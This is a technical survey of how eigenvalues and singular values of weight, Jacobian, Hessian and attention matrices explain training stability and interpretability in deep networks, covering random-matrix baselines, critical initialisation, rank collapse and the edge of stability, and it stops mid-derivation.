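# Spectral and matrix-theoretic approaches to the stability and interpretability of deep networks

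## The matrices in a neural network and what their spectra measure

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. In its most basic form, it passes an input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every component. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which computes how the loss (a number that measures the network's errors) changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers compute further matrices from the trained network, mostly tables of derivatives and correlations.

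Spectral analysis is the study of these matrices through their eigenvalues and singular values. Researchers use it to explain why training is stable or unstable and to find out what a network represents internally.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a square matrix $A$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $A$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale factor: $Av = \lambda v$. Take

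$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ sends $(0,1)$ to $(0,5)$ and $(1,-2)$ to $(3,-6)$, so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. It can stretch a vector more than fivefold because these two eigenvectors are not at right angles. For example, it sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,9)$, which is 6.71 times as long. The vector $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,-2)$ and $(0,3)$, which partly cancel. $W$ scales the first by 3 and the second by 5, so they cancel less completely.

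Singular values measure the stretching directly. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix, square or not, as a sum of rank-one pieces $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, calls the $v_k$ input directions and the $u_k$ output directions. Each piece measures how far the input lies along $v_k$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_k \ge 0$, and produces a vector along $u_k$. For the example,

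$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece takes the direction $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$, with singular value $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The second takes $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, with $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The input directions are always at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values gives the best approximation of $W$ by a matrix of lower rank.

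The word "spectrum" covers both eigenvalues and singular values. For a symmetric matrix the difference hardly matters, since the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. For other matrices, singular values describe how much one multiplication can stretch or shrink a vector, while eigenvalues describe the long-run effect of multiplying by the same matrix repeatedly.

A few summary numbers recur throughout the literature. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 6.71 in the example, and gives the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is exactly 3 here. In a large matrix the smallest singular value is often close to zero, which makes this ratio enormous and erratic, so some researchers divide by the median instead and get quite different figures. Spectral entropy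 uses all the singular values. It is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ of their shares of the total, $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$. In the example the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension of rank because rank can only be a whole number and is hard to optimise. Their effective rank is the exponential of the spectral entropy. A matrix with $r$ equal singular values has effective rank $r$, and $W$, whose ordinary rank is 2, has effective rank 1.75. Multiplying $W$ by ten multiplies its spectral norm by ten but does not change its condition number or effective rank, which depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

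### From weights to curvature

The singular values of a layer's weight matrix are the factors by which the layer scales the corresponding input directions before the nonlinearity. If a singular value is zero, the layer removes the input's component in that direction.

The input Jacobian $J(x)$ extends this to the whole network. It holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, at one particular input $x$. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) writes it as a product in which the weight matrices alternate with matrices of slopes. For a network of three layers it is

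$$J(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the nonlinear function in layer $i$ at the input $x$. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the slopes are 0 or 1, so $D_i$ simply switches some neurons off. The spectral norm of $J(x)$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves away from $x$. A bound on that rate over all inputs is a Lipschitz constant, which Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, treats as the worst-case sensitivity of a network to small perturbations.

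Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers gives such a bound with little computation, provided the slopes never exceed 1, but the bound is usually loose. Two layers that both equal $W$, with no nonlinearity between them, have a combined spectral norm of 41.2, while the product of their norms is 45. The two values differ because the input that the first layer amplifies most does not come out in the direction that the second layer amplifies most.

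Feature attribution uses the same derivatives to give each input feature, such as a pixel or a token, a score for its contribution to one output. These scores describe the inputs one at a time, whereas the spectrum of $J(x)$ describes directions that mix all the inputs.

Differentiating the outputs with respect to the parameters instead gives the parameter Jacobian $J_\theta$, with one row for every output on every training example and one column for every parameter. Its singular values measure how far a small change in the parameters can move the outputs, and its singular vectors identify the combinations of outputs that move. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is $J_\theta J_\theta^\top$. Each entry is the inner product of the parameter gradients for two examples, and is large when a training step on one example also changes the output on the other. The eigenvectors of the NTK with large eigenvalues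 are patterns across the training examples that gradient descent can fit quickly.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) derives the spectrum of the NTK from the spectra of the weights for a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Under an assumption on the data, every nonzero eigenvalue is a squared singular value of one layer plus a squared singular value of the other. In the running example, if both layers equal $W$ and all input directions carry equal weight, the eigenvalues are $45+45=90$, $45+5=50$, $5+45=50$ and $5+5=10$.

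The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. It is large and positive across a steep valley, near zero where the loss is flat, and negative where the loss curves downward. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, affects how large a step gradient descent can take without becoming unstable. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) splits the Hessian into two terms. The first is the Gauss–Newton matrix $G = J_\theta^\top B J_\theta$, where $B$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. $G$ is the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation in the parameters, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The second term comes from the curvature of the network's outputs as a function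 of the parameters.

If the loss is squared error, $B$ is a multiple of the identity, so $G$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the NTK up to a constant factor. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the match is not exact. Meterez and colleagues compared $G$ with $H$ on a language model of 150 million parameters and found that their leading eigenvalues agree when the Adam optimiser's per-parameter rescaling is left out. Findings about the top of the Hessian spectrum and the top of the NTK spectrum are therefore often the same finding, and may not be separate evidence.

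The last matrix, the activation covariance, involves no derivatives. It is $\frac{1}{n} X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are one layer's activation vectors for $n$ inputs, with their mean subtracted. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the activations, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) explains that when a few eigenvalues dominate, most of the variation lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

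### The residual stream and the two matrices of an attention head

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. A layer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

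A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. For a token with vector $x_i$ it computes a score with every token $x_j$ it may draw on,

$$x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j,$$

divides by a constant, and turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. It then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$ to the stream of token $i$. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix, which determines where the head takes information from. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, which determines what it copies from there. The products are better objects of study than the four factors: one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix, compensate in $W_K$, and leave the behaviour of the head unchanged.

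A head's QK and OV matrices are large but have low rank. The model that Meterez and colleagues trained has a 1,024-dimensional residual stream and 16 heads, so each head has 64 dimensions under the usual division. These matrices are then 1,024 by 1,024, with at most 64 nonzero singular values each. An SVD reduces the OV matrix to at most 64 pairs of directions in the residual stream, one for the head's input and one for its output. For the QK matrix, each pair has one direction for the token that attends and one for the token it attends to.

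### What pure noise looks like

With four samples for each variable, pure noise produces a covariance matrix with eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. If the covariance of some activations has eigenvalues in this range, the apparent ninefold difference in variance between directions could come from noise alone.

To see why, let $N$ variables be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and draw $M$ samples of them. The true covariance is the identity matrix, so every true eigenvalue is 1. The covariance computed from the samples is another matter. As $N$ and $M$ grow with a fixed ratio $c = N/M \le 1$, its eigenvalues spread out and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

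$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi c\, x}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{c})^2, \quad b = (1+\sqrt{c})^2.$$

With $c = 1/4$ the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The band between them, called the bulk, shrinks to the point 1 only when samples far outnumber variables. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) uses the same law to describe freshly initialised weight matrices, so the law serves as a baseline for a layer that has learned nothing. Trained weights often have singular values outside the bulk.

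How strong must a real signal be before it leaves the bulk? Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, let a few true eigenvalues differ from 1. A true eigenvalue $\ell$ produces a separate sample eigenvalue only if $\ell > 1 + \sqrt{c}$, and that sample eigenvalue settles at

$$\ell\left(1 + \frac{c}{\ell - 1}\right).$$

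At $c = 1/4$ the threshold is 1.5. A direction with true variance 1.4 produces no outlier, however large the matrices are. One with true variance 2 produces an outlier at 2.5, which overstates the variance. Baik and colleagues proved the threshold for complex Gaussian data and conjectured that it also holds for real data. According to *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008), it holds for real and non-Gaussian variables too.

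The threshold for the true eigenvalue, $1+\sqrt{c}$, is easy to confuse with the edge of the observed bulk, $(1+\sqrt{c})^2$. Ettori's thesis treats the two as equivalent in one passage. Using the bulk edge as the threshold at $c = 1/4$ would require a true variance of 2.25, when 1.5 is enough.

For weight matrices, a version about singular values is more useful. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) adds a rank-one signal $\theta u v^\top$ to an $n \times m$ noise matrix whose entries have variance $1/m$, with $c = n/m \le 1$. The singular values of the noise fill the interval from $1-\sqrt{c}$ to $1+\sqrt{c}$, and the signal produces an outlier only if $\theta > c^{1/4}$. The paper also gives formulas for the outlier's location and for the squared overlap between the top singular vector of the sum and the true direction $u$ (the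 squared cosine of the angle between them). For a square matrix, the outlier lies at $\theta + 1/\theta$ and the squared overlap is $1 - 1/\theta^2$.

| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

The last column matters for interpreting singular vectors. An outlier that has only just left the bulk is evidence of a signal, but at $\theta = 1.1$ its singular vector is about 65 degrees from the true direction. A matrix whose spectrum has no outliers may still have structure, because a signal below the threshold leaves the top singular value where it would be with noise alone.

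These theorems hold in the limit of large matrices and assume that the signal is independent of the noise. Gradient descent breaks the independence assumption because every update depends on the random initial weights. An outlier in a trained network still counts as a departure from noise, but I expect the formulas for its strength and direction to be approximate at best.

### Computing the spectrum of a matrix too large to store

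A Hessian has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. The model of Meterez and colleagues has 168 million parameters, including the embedding layers, so its Hessian has about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up more than 100 petabytes. Even if the matrix could be stored, the number of operations needed to decompose it exactly grows as the cube of the number of parameters.

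The way out is that one can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever forming it. Take the gradient of the loss, form its inner product with a fixed vector $v$, and differentiate the resulting number once more:

$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\left(\nabla_\theta L \cdot v\right).$$

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ takes two backpropagation passes and memory proportional to the number of parameters. On an image network of 23 million parameters, one product over 128 images took about five seconds on an ordinary Apple processor. For models spread over many processors, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compute the gradient at two nearby points, $\theta + \varepsilon v$ and $\theta - \varepsilon v$, and divide the difference by $2\varepsilon$. They used this method on language models of up to 100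 billion parameters. It introduces a small error, typically of order $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in the coarser 16-bit format bfloat16.

Power iteration is the simplest method that needs only such products. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies by the matrix and rescales the result to length one. The component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value outgrows the rest. For singular values, the same procedure is applied to $W^\top W$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values, 45 and 5 in the example. Starting from $(1,0)$, the estimate of the spectral norm is 6.67 after one multiplication and 6.708 after two. Convergence is fast here because 45 is nine times 5, but it can take many steps when the top two eigenvalues are close. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) provide software in *PyHessian* that finds the top Hessian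 eigenvalues this way, but warn that a few top eigenvalues may not represent the loss surface of a network with millions of parameters.

The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products. Power iteration discards each vector as soon as it has the next one, while Lanczos combines them all. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ by the rule

$$\beta_{k+1} q_{k+1} = H q_k - \alpha_k q_k - \beta_k q_{k-1}, \qquad \alpha_k = q_k^\top H q_k,$$

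where $\beta_{k+1}$ is whatever number gives $q_{k+1}$ length one. After $m$ steps the coefficients form an $m \times m$ matrix with nonzero entries only on and beside its diagonal, small enough to decompose exactly. Its extreme eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of $H$. With a random starting vector, each of its eigenvalues also stands for a whole group of eigenvalues of $H$, and the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector estimates what share of the spectrum that group makes up. The result is an estimate of the full distribution, under the name stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

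Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network of 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the exact density. With 90 steps and slight smoothing, the estimated and exact densities were almost indistinguishable.

The main practical problem is that rounding errors gradually make the vectors $q_k$ lose their perpendicularity. The algorithm then produces "ghosts", spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Storing every vector and correcting each new one against all the others prevents this. Meterez and colleagues did this for 1,200 steps, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory for a single checkpoint, spread over 16 GPUs.

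The extra steps improve resolution near zero, where almost all the eigenvalues of a Hessian lie. As a rule of thumb, $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest, so 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than $\lambda_1$. According to Meterez and colleagues, earlier runs on large language models, including those of Granziol and Juarev, used some 10 to 20 steps. By the same rule, those runs resolve eigenvalues only down to about 100 to 400 times smaller than $\lambda_1$, so they are good evidence only about the largest eigenvalues of very large models.

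## How signals and gradients grow or shrink through the layers

Deep networks can fail to train because the gradient that should adjust the early layers arrives far too small or far too large. The input Jacobian, with its alternating weight matrices $W_l$ and diagonal slope matrices $D_l$, explains why. Suppose layer $l$ computes $h_l = W_l a_{l-1} + b_l$ and then $a_l = \phi(h_l)$, starting from $a_0 = x$ and ending with the output $h_L$. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes $a_1$ by $D_1 W_1\delta$, and continuing to the output gives

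$$J(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

Backpropagation uses the same factors in reverse order. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to the input is $J^\top g$. Since $J$ and $J^\top$ have the same singular values, a network that shrinks small differences between inputs also shrinks gradients.

Products of many similar factors tend to grow or shrink exponentially. If every layer lengthens a typical vector by a factor of 1.1, 50 layers lengthen it by a factor of about 117. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the length remains.

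### Critical initialisation

Before training, the random initial weights determine the gain per layer. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied wide networks whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width, and whose biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Multiplying a vector by such a weight matrix multiplies its squared length by $\sigma_w^2$ on average, and the slopes contribute their mean square. The mean squared singular value of one layer is therefore

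$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(h)^2\right],$$

and after $L$ layers it is $\chi^L$. If $\chi < 1$, gradients vanish and all inputs end up with nearly the same representation. If $\chi > 1$, gradients explode and similar inputs drift apart. Critical initialisation sets $\chi = 1$, a condition also known as the edge of chaos. In a ReLU network half the slopes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the critical value is $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. For tanh the slopes depend on the size of $h$, and a whole curve of pairs $(\sigma_w^2, \sigma_b^2)$ is critical.

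Below the critical point, differences between inputs decay over a characteristic depth of $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$ layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and found that they could train networks up to about $6\xi$ layers deep, which is about 57 layers at $\chi = 0.9$. The limit did not depend noticeably on the dataset or the optimiser. They had no explanation for the factor of six.

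They also used dropout, which switches off random activations during training, to test whether stable gradients are enough to make a network trainable. With dropout, gradients can stay stable in size while two copies of the same input drift apart. Switching off 1% of activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. A trainable network must therefore preserve both the similarities between inputs and the size of the gradient.

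The formula for $\chi$ is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a narrow network the gain fluctuates from layer to layer, and fluctuating gains with a mean of one usually multiply to less than one (for example, 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated that the critical $\sigma_w^2$ of a tanh network rises by about $8/N$ when $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$. After travelling back through 96 layers of a typical network of width 64, the squared gradient is 8% of its starting value without this correction and 83% with it. Despite this, 96-layer networks reached 90.3% accuracy on MNIST with the correction and 89.3% without it, a difference within the statistical error.

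### Dynamical isometry

A mean squared singular value of one still allows most singular values to be near zero and a few to be large. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution. The simplest case is a network without nonlinearities and with Gaussian weights at the critical scale. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of one square Gaussian layer already range from 0 to 2. For a product of $L$ layers the largest is

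$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}} \approx \sqrt{eL},$$

or 11.7 at 50 layers, while many of the others crowd towards zero. Gradients along those directions almost disappear even though the average is exactly right.

Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values stay close to one. Gaussian weights cannot meet it in a deep network, because the weight matrices themselves spread the singular values. Orthogonal weights can, because an orthogonal matrix times $\sigma_w$ stretches every vector by the same factor, so any spread comes from the slopes.

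A piecewise-linear version of tanh, with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere, shows why tanh works. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons have slope 1, the critical condition is $\sigma_w^2 = 1/p$, so no layer can stretch a vector by more than $1/\sqrt{p}$. Moving along the critical curve towards $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ shrinks the activations and brings $p$ close to 1. At $p = 1 - 1/L$, all $L$ layers together can stretch a vector by at most $(1-1/L)^{-L/2}$, which approaches about 1.65 as $L$ grows.

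This option does not work for ReLU, because making the activations smaller does not change their signs, so $p$ stays at one half. Each layer removes half the components and must amplify the rest by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the average at one. With orthogonal weights and 200 layers, Pennington and colleagues' formula gives a largest singular value of about 23.

To test whether this matters for training, they compared critical networks of 200 layers and width 400 on CIFAR-10. All had a mean squared singular value of one, and they tuned the learning rate for each combination of network and optimiser. With all four optimisers they tried, the orthogonal tanh network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$, the closest to isometry, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. With plain gradient descent, the number of steps that orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew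 only as $\sqrt{L}$. Speed and accuracy both peaked at a small but nonzero activation size rather than at perfect isometry, which requires an effectively linear network.

Orthogonal weights also did better in Caesar's experiments on MNIST. With tanh, width 64 and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, networks of 32 layers reached 94.4% accuracy with Gaussian weights and 95.4% with orthogonal ones. At 96 layers the figures were 71.3% and 94.3%.

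According to *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025), very deep networks require a subspace on which every layer preserves lengths, so full isometry may be unnecessary. In the paper's experiments on feedforward, residual and convolutional networks, imposing such a subspace at initialisation was enough to stabilise training.

### The product bound on sensitivity

For a network of $L$ layers whose slopes never exceed 1, the Lipschitz bound from multiplying spectral norms is

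$$\|J(x)\|_2 \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2,$$

at every input $x$. The linear Gaussian network shows how loose it can be. Its Jacobian is the same at every input, so the formula for $s_{\max}$ gives its exact Lipschitz constant in the limit of large width, while each layer has a spectral norm of 2.

| Layers | Exact Lipschitz constant | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 32 |
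| 10 | 5.3 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At 50 layers, the bound is too large by a factor of about $10^{14}$ because the directions that independent random layers amplify most are not aligned. The bound is exact for a linear network with orthogonal weights because each layer scales all directions equally.

The bound is still useful as a guarantee, so some training methods constrain every layer's spectral norm. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) point out in *Attention is not all you need* that finding the exact Lipschitz constant can be NP-hard even for shallow networks. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, according to Luo. Its scores are products of token vectors, so their derivatives grow with the size of those vectors. A bound of this kind for a transformer therefore needs some limit on the size of the inputs.

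### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output: $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$. If $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the branch $F$, the layer's Jacobian is $I + J_F$, whose singular values all lie within $\|J_F\|_2$ of one. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the identity plus products of one or more branch Jacobians. A gradient can therefore reach the early layers even when every branch has a small Jacobian.

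The drawback of residual branches is that they can make the signal grow with depth. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) calculated that a random branch of strength $\alpha$ can multiply the squared length of the signal by $1+\alpha^2$. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), 50 such branches multiply it by $2^{50}$. With $L$ branches and $\alpha^2 = 1/L$, the total factor is $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$. This is the reason for scaling residual branches by $1/\sqrt{L}$.

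Layer normalisation controls growth by rescaling each token's vector to a fixed size, and its effect depends on where it is applied. The original transformer normalised after the addition (post-LN), so the Jacobian is $J_{\mathrm{LN}}(I + J_F)$. If the branch and the stream have equal variance, normalisation divides their sum by $\sqrt{2}$. A gradient that follows only the skip connections through 24 of these steps shrinks to about 1/4,096 of its original size. This does not prove that the full gradient vanishes, because paths through the branches also contribute. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives the same caution about its own decomposition.

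Normalising only the input of each branch (pre-LN) gives $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$ and leaves the identity term intact. However, the residual stream can then grow exponentially over the layers, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that normalising both the input and the output of each branch makes the variance grow roughly linearly. DeepNorm keeps post-LN but makes the branches small relative to the stream. According to *DeepLoop* (2026), for $N$ transformer blocks it multiplies the skip connection by $(2N)^{1/4}$ and scales some of the initial branch weights by $(8N)^{-1/4}$. With 100 blocks, these factors are 3.8 and 0.19.

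*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds that in trained language models, about 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations that singular values do not capture. By itself this is weak evidence of learned structure, because almost 99% of the eigenvalues of a random real 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are also complex, with only about 51 real ones on average. That matrix size matches the residual stream width of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models studied.

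### Rank collapse in attention

Attention can also destroy information by making token vectors more alike. Each head replaces a token's vector with a weighted average over tokens, and these averages lie closer together than the original vectors. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens can shrink toward zero doubly exponentially with depth. The matrix of token vectors then approaches rank one, so researchers call this rank collapse.

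If $r$ measures how far the tokens are from a common vector, one layer reduces it to at most $c\,r^3$, where $c$ depends on the weights. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three. One power of $r$ comes from the vectors being averaged. The other two come from the scores, because tokens that are more alike have more similar attention patterns and so receive more similar averages.

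The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and initial differences, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token vectors collapsed within a few layers. This test may understate how well the feed-forward networks in those models can counteract collapse, because removing the connections gave them inputs unlike any they were trained on.

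Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, traced the problem to the singular values of the attention matrix. For $T$ mutually orthogonal input tokens at initialisation, the largest singular value approaches 1 and the second is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the query and key weights. With 1,024 tokens and $\sigma = 1$, the second is only 0.06. A single layer therefore does little more than average all the tokens, and longer contexts make this worse. They proved that subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight, which removes the outlying singular value, prevents the collapse caused by long contexts.

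Rank collapse also blocks learning. If all tokens are identical, a head's attention weights don't affect its output, so the gradients of the query and key weights are zero. Noci and colleagues proved this under the assumption of uniform attention.

Skip connections are the main protection because they carry each token's own vector past the averaging. However, Noci and colleagues showed that tokens still align as depth grows when the branches are at full strength, and that the $1/\sqrt{L}$ scaling prevents this. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, but *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) refutes this with value matrices for which attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full. For other value matrices, collapse still happens exponentially fast.

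### Recent work on initialising transformers

Larger query and key weights make attention less uniform, but *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) showed that they can cause a different failure, called entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt write the standard deviation of the initial attention scores as $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For normalised, unrelated tokens, the critical value is $\beta_c = \sqrt{2}$, which means a standard deviation of about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Below this value, attention is nearly uniform and causes rank collapse unless skip connections prevent it. Above it, entropy collapse occurs: each token attends mostly to a few others that the random weights happen to select, and skip connections do not fix this.

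They therefore recommend small query and key weights, together with skip connections strong enough for the network's depth. A 60-layer BERT-style model failed to train when initialised in either collapsed regime, as the theory predicted. They also tried subtracting the average value vector from the attention output, which is equivalent to subtracting $1/T$ from the attention weights. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where ordinary attention failed.

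Other proposals change the attention matrix itself. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) makes it orthogonal, so that it preserves rank without skip connections. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) finds that rank decays more slowly in the early layers when the matrix's columns, as well as its rows, sum to one, but that skip connections are still essential. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) keeps standard attention and chooses initial weights that lower an upper bound on the condition number of its Jacobian. It reports better results on image and language tasks, but describes the bound as an indirect proxy. Bounds on Jacobians can be loose, so these results do not show that better conditioning caused the improvement.

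Most of this theory concerns initialisation. *Force without transmission* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) instead studies rank collapse during training, which it caused by weakening the skip connections of small language models to 2% of their normal strength. Hofmann and Mäder tried to undo the collapse with extra loss terms that reward diversity among tokens. None worked, even though one kind produced a gradient about a tenth as large as the main task's. In nearly all the collapsed networks, the task gradient on the query and key weights was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks.

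Restoring the skip connections to full strength at once raised this gradient by a factor of at least about $10^7$ before any weight had changed. When Hofmann and Mäder restored them gradually, the rank recovered in all 18 networks, but the loss remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of cross-entropy) above that of healthy networks at the same training step. Part of this gap may be due to lost training time, but a normal rank was clearly not enough to show that a network had recovered.

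## The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the learning rate

The learning rate limits how much curvature gradient descent can tolerate. Near a minimum $\theta^*$ the loss is roughly quadratic, with gradient $H(\theta - \theta^*)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (I - \eta H)(\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $0 < \lambda < 2/\eta$.

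With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is below 200. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - 0.01\lambda$. At $\lambda = 150$ this factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but still halves the error. At $\lambda = 210$ it is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 0.999, and halving the error takes about 700 steps, so the small eigenvalues determine how long training takes.

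### The bulk and the outliers

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that most studies of the Hessian spectrum found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. Some eigenvalues are negative, but much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones.

Vardan Papyan traced the outlier eigenvalues of a classifier's Hessian to the classes in the data. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is a weighted sum of outer products of gradients, taken over examples and outputs. Gradients from examples of the same class resemble one another, so each is roughly a class mean plus individual variation. The class means contribute about one large rank-one term per class, so a network that distinguishes ten classes tends to have about ten outliers. The individual variation spreads over many directions and produces the bulk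 of the spectrum. With squared error, the neural tangent kernel has the same outliers.

### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The sharpness typically rose until it reached about $2/\eta$, then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness started rising again, which is good evidence that the stability limit had been holding it down.

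A quadratic loss cannot produce this behaviour, because its curvature never changes. Damian, Nichani and Lee found the explanation in the third-order terms of the loss, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend their analysis. Let $u$ be the top eigenvector of the Hessian at a point where the sharpness $S$ equals $2/\eta$. If the parameters move a distance $x$ along $u$, the gradient becomes approximately

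$$\nabla L + \frac{2}{\eta}\,x\,u + \frac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla S.$$

The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, since differentiating the curvature along $u$ gives the gradient of the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against this term and so reduces the sharpness. The term contains $x^2$, so it has the same effect on both sides of the valley.

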